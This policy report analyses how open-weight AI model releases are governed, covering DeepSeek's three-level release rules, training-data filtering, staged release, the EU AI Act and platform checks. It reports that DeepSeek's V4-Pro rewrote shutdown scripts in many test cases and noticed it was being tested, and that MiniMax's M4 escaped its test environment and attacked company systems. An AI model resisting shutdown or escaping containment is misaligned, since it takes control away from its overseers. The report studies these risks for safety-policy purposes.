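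India's 1974 nuclear test gave nuclear suppliers a clear warning without killing anyone, and they still had time to act. The test came 14 years after India started its Canadian-supplied reactor, and other countries could not easily copy the bomb. A dangerous open model, however, would be available in every country on the day of its release. Thousands of people might already have it by the time an attack persuaded governments to agree on a limit.

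Nuclear suppliers also kept some influence after a sale, because reactors need fuel and spare parts. A 1978 American law led the US to stop supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, though France later supplied it instead. A developer has no such influence over people who have downloaded its weights. It can only withhold the next model, which matters less to someone satisfied with the current one.

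The nuclear suppliers' rules mostly restricted what other countries could buy. A limit on weights would directly restrict Chinese companies that are using open release to catch up, so China would be giving up more than the suppliers did. The US would find it easier to copy the suppliers' approach if the two countries were equally advanced, or if Chinese companies had other ways to reach foreign customers.

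Countries without nuclear weapons resented the suppliers' rules, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. Governments that want open weights for independence could object to a US–Chinese limit for the same reason. Private copies of the weights for their cyber-defence agencies might persuade some of them, but every copy would have to stay secret because anyone who obtained one could make more, whereas a supplier could export a reactor without giving the recipient the means to build others.

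## Which release rules short of a ban are being tried?

No international limit on open weights exists yet, but some developers have begun to set conditions on their own releases, and the European Union regulates the most capable open models along with closed ones. DeepSeek has the most detailed company rules and published a 12-page summary of them on December 3, 2026.

### DeepSeek's three levels

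DeepSeek now approves hosted access and the release of weights separately, so a model available on its servers may not qualify for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists the four areas in which the company assesses each model: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that in each area DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the company plans to release a model's weights, it also tests the model with external safeguards switched off, since these don't come with the weights.

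DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Comparison with DeepSeek's "red lines", strict safeguards and committee approval |
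| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

DeepSeek's red lines mark the risks it will not accept. At L2, the company must favour safeguards that still work after release and must consider releasing the model in stages, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

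Suppose DeepSeek trains a model with the following scores, which are invented.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 65 | 40 | L1 |

The new model averages 57.5, well below the closed models' 72.5, but its cyberattack score puts it at L3 in that area. DeepSeek could still approve it for hosted access. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin for cyberattacks or weaken the model's cyberattack ability. If retraining cut the cyberattack score to 70, the model would be at L2 for both cyberattacks and manipulation, and the committee could approve its release after the required tests.

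The lowest level can include models with serious flaws. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the dangerous abilities of V4-Pro's August version were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. That would apparently put it at L1. But the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without external safeguards, and in 12% with them. Deliberate attempts to get past its safety training lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

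The shutdown result should be read with some caution, because the model often recognised that it was being tested in that kind of test. Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, so it did not examine what fine-tuning might add. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation but could not change or veto the findings.

### When developers measure themselves against one another

A model's level can fall without any change to the model. For example, the invented model originally scored 82 for cyberattacks, and its level could fall if DeepSeek kept the weights private while rivals launched new models.

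| Event | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes its model | 60 | 80 | L3 |
| A US laboratory launches a better closed model | 60 | 90 | L2 |
| Another developer publishes better weights | 84 | 90 | L1 |

The drop from L2 to L1 is reasonable if marginal risk is the standard, since attackers can already download a better model. The drop from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. Most attackers can use the new closed model only through a provider that monitors them, so its launch does little to reduce the danger of publishing DeepSeek's weights.

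If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, releases at L2 would raise the limit for L1, but releases at L1 would not, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the best available. After five L2 releases, each scoring 5% higher than the last, the L1 limit would be 28% higher, and every developer could publish models up to that limit without comparing them with any red line.

DeepSeek partly addresses this problem. According to 程, when it estimates a risk, it records both the release's marginal contribution and how much the release adds to the total from earlier ones. That would slow the rise if a high total could block a release. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. A fixed limit, such as a model completing a particular simulated intrusion without help, would stay the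 same no matter how many rivals passed it.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Unlike refusal training, filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and an attacker has less to recover from the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about that subject than unfiltered models and performed about as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was far less effective than it was on models protected only by later safety training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search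 tool. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3.

Filtering sometimes has a smaller effect. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, filtering reduced a model's above-chance performance on questions about weapons of mass destruction by about a third.

Moonshot tried the method on a much larger model. It removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made. It also doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

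These figures suggest that a developer can weaken a dangerous ability and still have a competitive product, since K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December. They don't show that the model was safe to publish, because it still matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests. The scores also don't measure whether an attacker could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on hacking material, which is easy to find.

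Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because a model can also learn to find software flaws from ordinary code.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and wait for problems to appear. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published four sizes of the model between February and November, starting with the smallest. When it released the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

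Staged release is much harder when early users receive the weights themselves. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Developers can avoid this problem by hosting the model for early users, as happened when governments tested Kimi K3. But delaying the release of the weights improves safety only if a bad test result would change the developer's plans.

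MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will provide them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). M4 launched in December 2026 and has 2.7 trillion parameters. In MiniMax's own tests, it broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's systems.

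MiniMax's restriction is better evidence of a safety motive than most decisions to withhold a model, because MiniMax described the danger when it announced the restriction, although that description also advertises the model. How well the restriction works depends on how MiniMax made it. If the public version merely refuses to use the restricted abilities, anyone with its weights may be able to restore them by fine-tuning. Restoring them would take an attacker much more work if MiniMax trained the public version without them.

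Giving only Chinese institutions access also leaves out most of the people who could use M4 for defence. Programmers around the world maintain open-source code, and those outside China would depend on the chosen institutions to report any flaws they found.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which people can use for many tasks. Their developers normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts free and open-source models from both duties, but their developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

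To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and must also publish information about the model's structure and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to obtain separate permission. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, which have $20 million thresholds, would therefore probably not qualify, but a model under DeepSeek's usual MIT licence could.

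The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, although the developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

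Kimi K3 is probably above it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token of training data. K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

tokens, or 16 trillion. Moonshot trained K2, a smaller model, on 15.5 trillion tokens and has probably used more for K3.

The European Union requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but still lets them publish the weights. Developers can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice (European Union, 2025). According to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, the code's focus for open-weight models, whose use developers can't monitor, is on safeguards before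 release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat is serious for Meta, which earns a lot of money in Europe, but weaker for a start-up with no European office.

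### Checks by hosting platforms

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites, so checks on those sites could reach many developers at once. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model's weights only after showing that they can manage the risks, and they see a role for the platforms that distribute models. Hugging Face could, for example, apply their proposal by refusing any large model whose developer had not supplied test results.

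Such a rule would cost little to enforce if the site only checked that the results were there. Very few organisations publish models as large as Kimi K3, so staff could also read the results. Testing every upload would be far more expensive. People add about 200 models derived from Qwen to Hugging Face each day. Giving each of those models ten attempts at a single simulated intrusion would cost $92,000 a day, at AISI's estimate of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2. Most derivatives are much smaller and would cost less to test, but the site would also need tests for other dangers.

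The site can't ignore these derivatives, because some are copies of large models with the safety training removed. As a compromise, it could require test results for large original models and test only derivatives that are popular or that users have reported.

Developers can publish a model without Hugging Face. In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral by posting a link to a file-sharing network, and Alibaba runs its own site, ModelScope. Platform checks would therefore mostly affect developers that want a large site's audience and tools. That includes most companies, since they want programmers and customers to find their models.

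### How the measures compare

| Measure | Which motives for release survive | What outsiders can check | Effect of one non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's levels | All at L1 and usually at L2. At L3, weakening rivals and making up for scarce chips suffer most | Test results and the reasons given for release, but not the full analysis of safety margins | Its new model can move other developers' models to a lower level |
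| Filtering training data | Nearly all | What the model can do, but not what was in the data | Attackers can use its unfiltered model |
| Staged release | Most, after a delay | The dates, but not always why the developer went ahead | The delay achieves little once it publishes a similar model |
| Withholding some abilities | Most, unless customers want those abilities | Whether the public version has them, but not who else does | Attackers can get the same abilities from its model |
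| EU AI Act | All, at some extra cost | Regulators can demand documents and test the model | Europeans can download its model from abroad |
| Platform checks | All, at little extra cost | Whether the developer supplied test results | Developers can move to a site without checks |

DeepSeek gives up little under its policy while its models trail the leaders. It would make a real sacrifice if it withheld an L2 model that customers and foreign cloud companies wanted. Withholding an L3 model would be weaker evidence of commitment, because a model that good would also earn more if it stayed closed. The Chinese business outlet Yicai doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek's ethics committee is made up of its own managers and staff, including the product team, though it can invite outside experts.

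In 2025, Digitimes cited a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The company now promises to include a summary of the tests and its reasons for release with every model, so outsiders will at least have more to examine than before.

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues complained that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. All of these measures have that weakness, but it undermines DeepSeek's policy more. The EU's legal requirements for Meta stay the same when another developer ignores the rules, whereas under DeepSeek's policy, a developer that publishes a dangerous model without testing it lowers the level of every weaker model and so reduces the checks that DeepSeek has to make.

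Several companies would have to adopt the same fixed limit to prevent this. According to Ma, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new safety restrictions. Together with DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax, they make most of the strongest open-weight models, so if all six accepted a limit, few other developers could exceed it.
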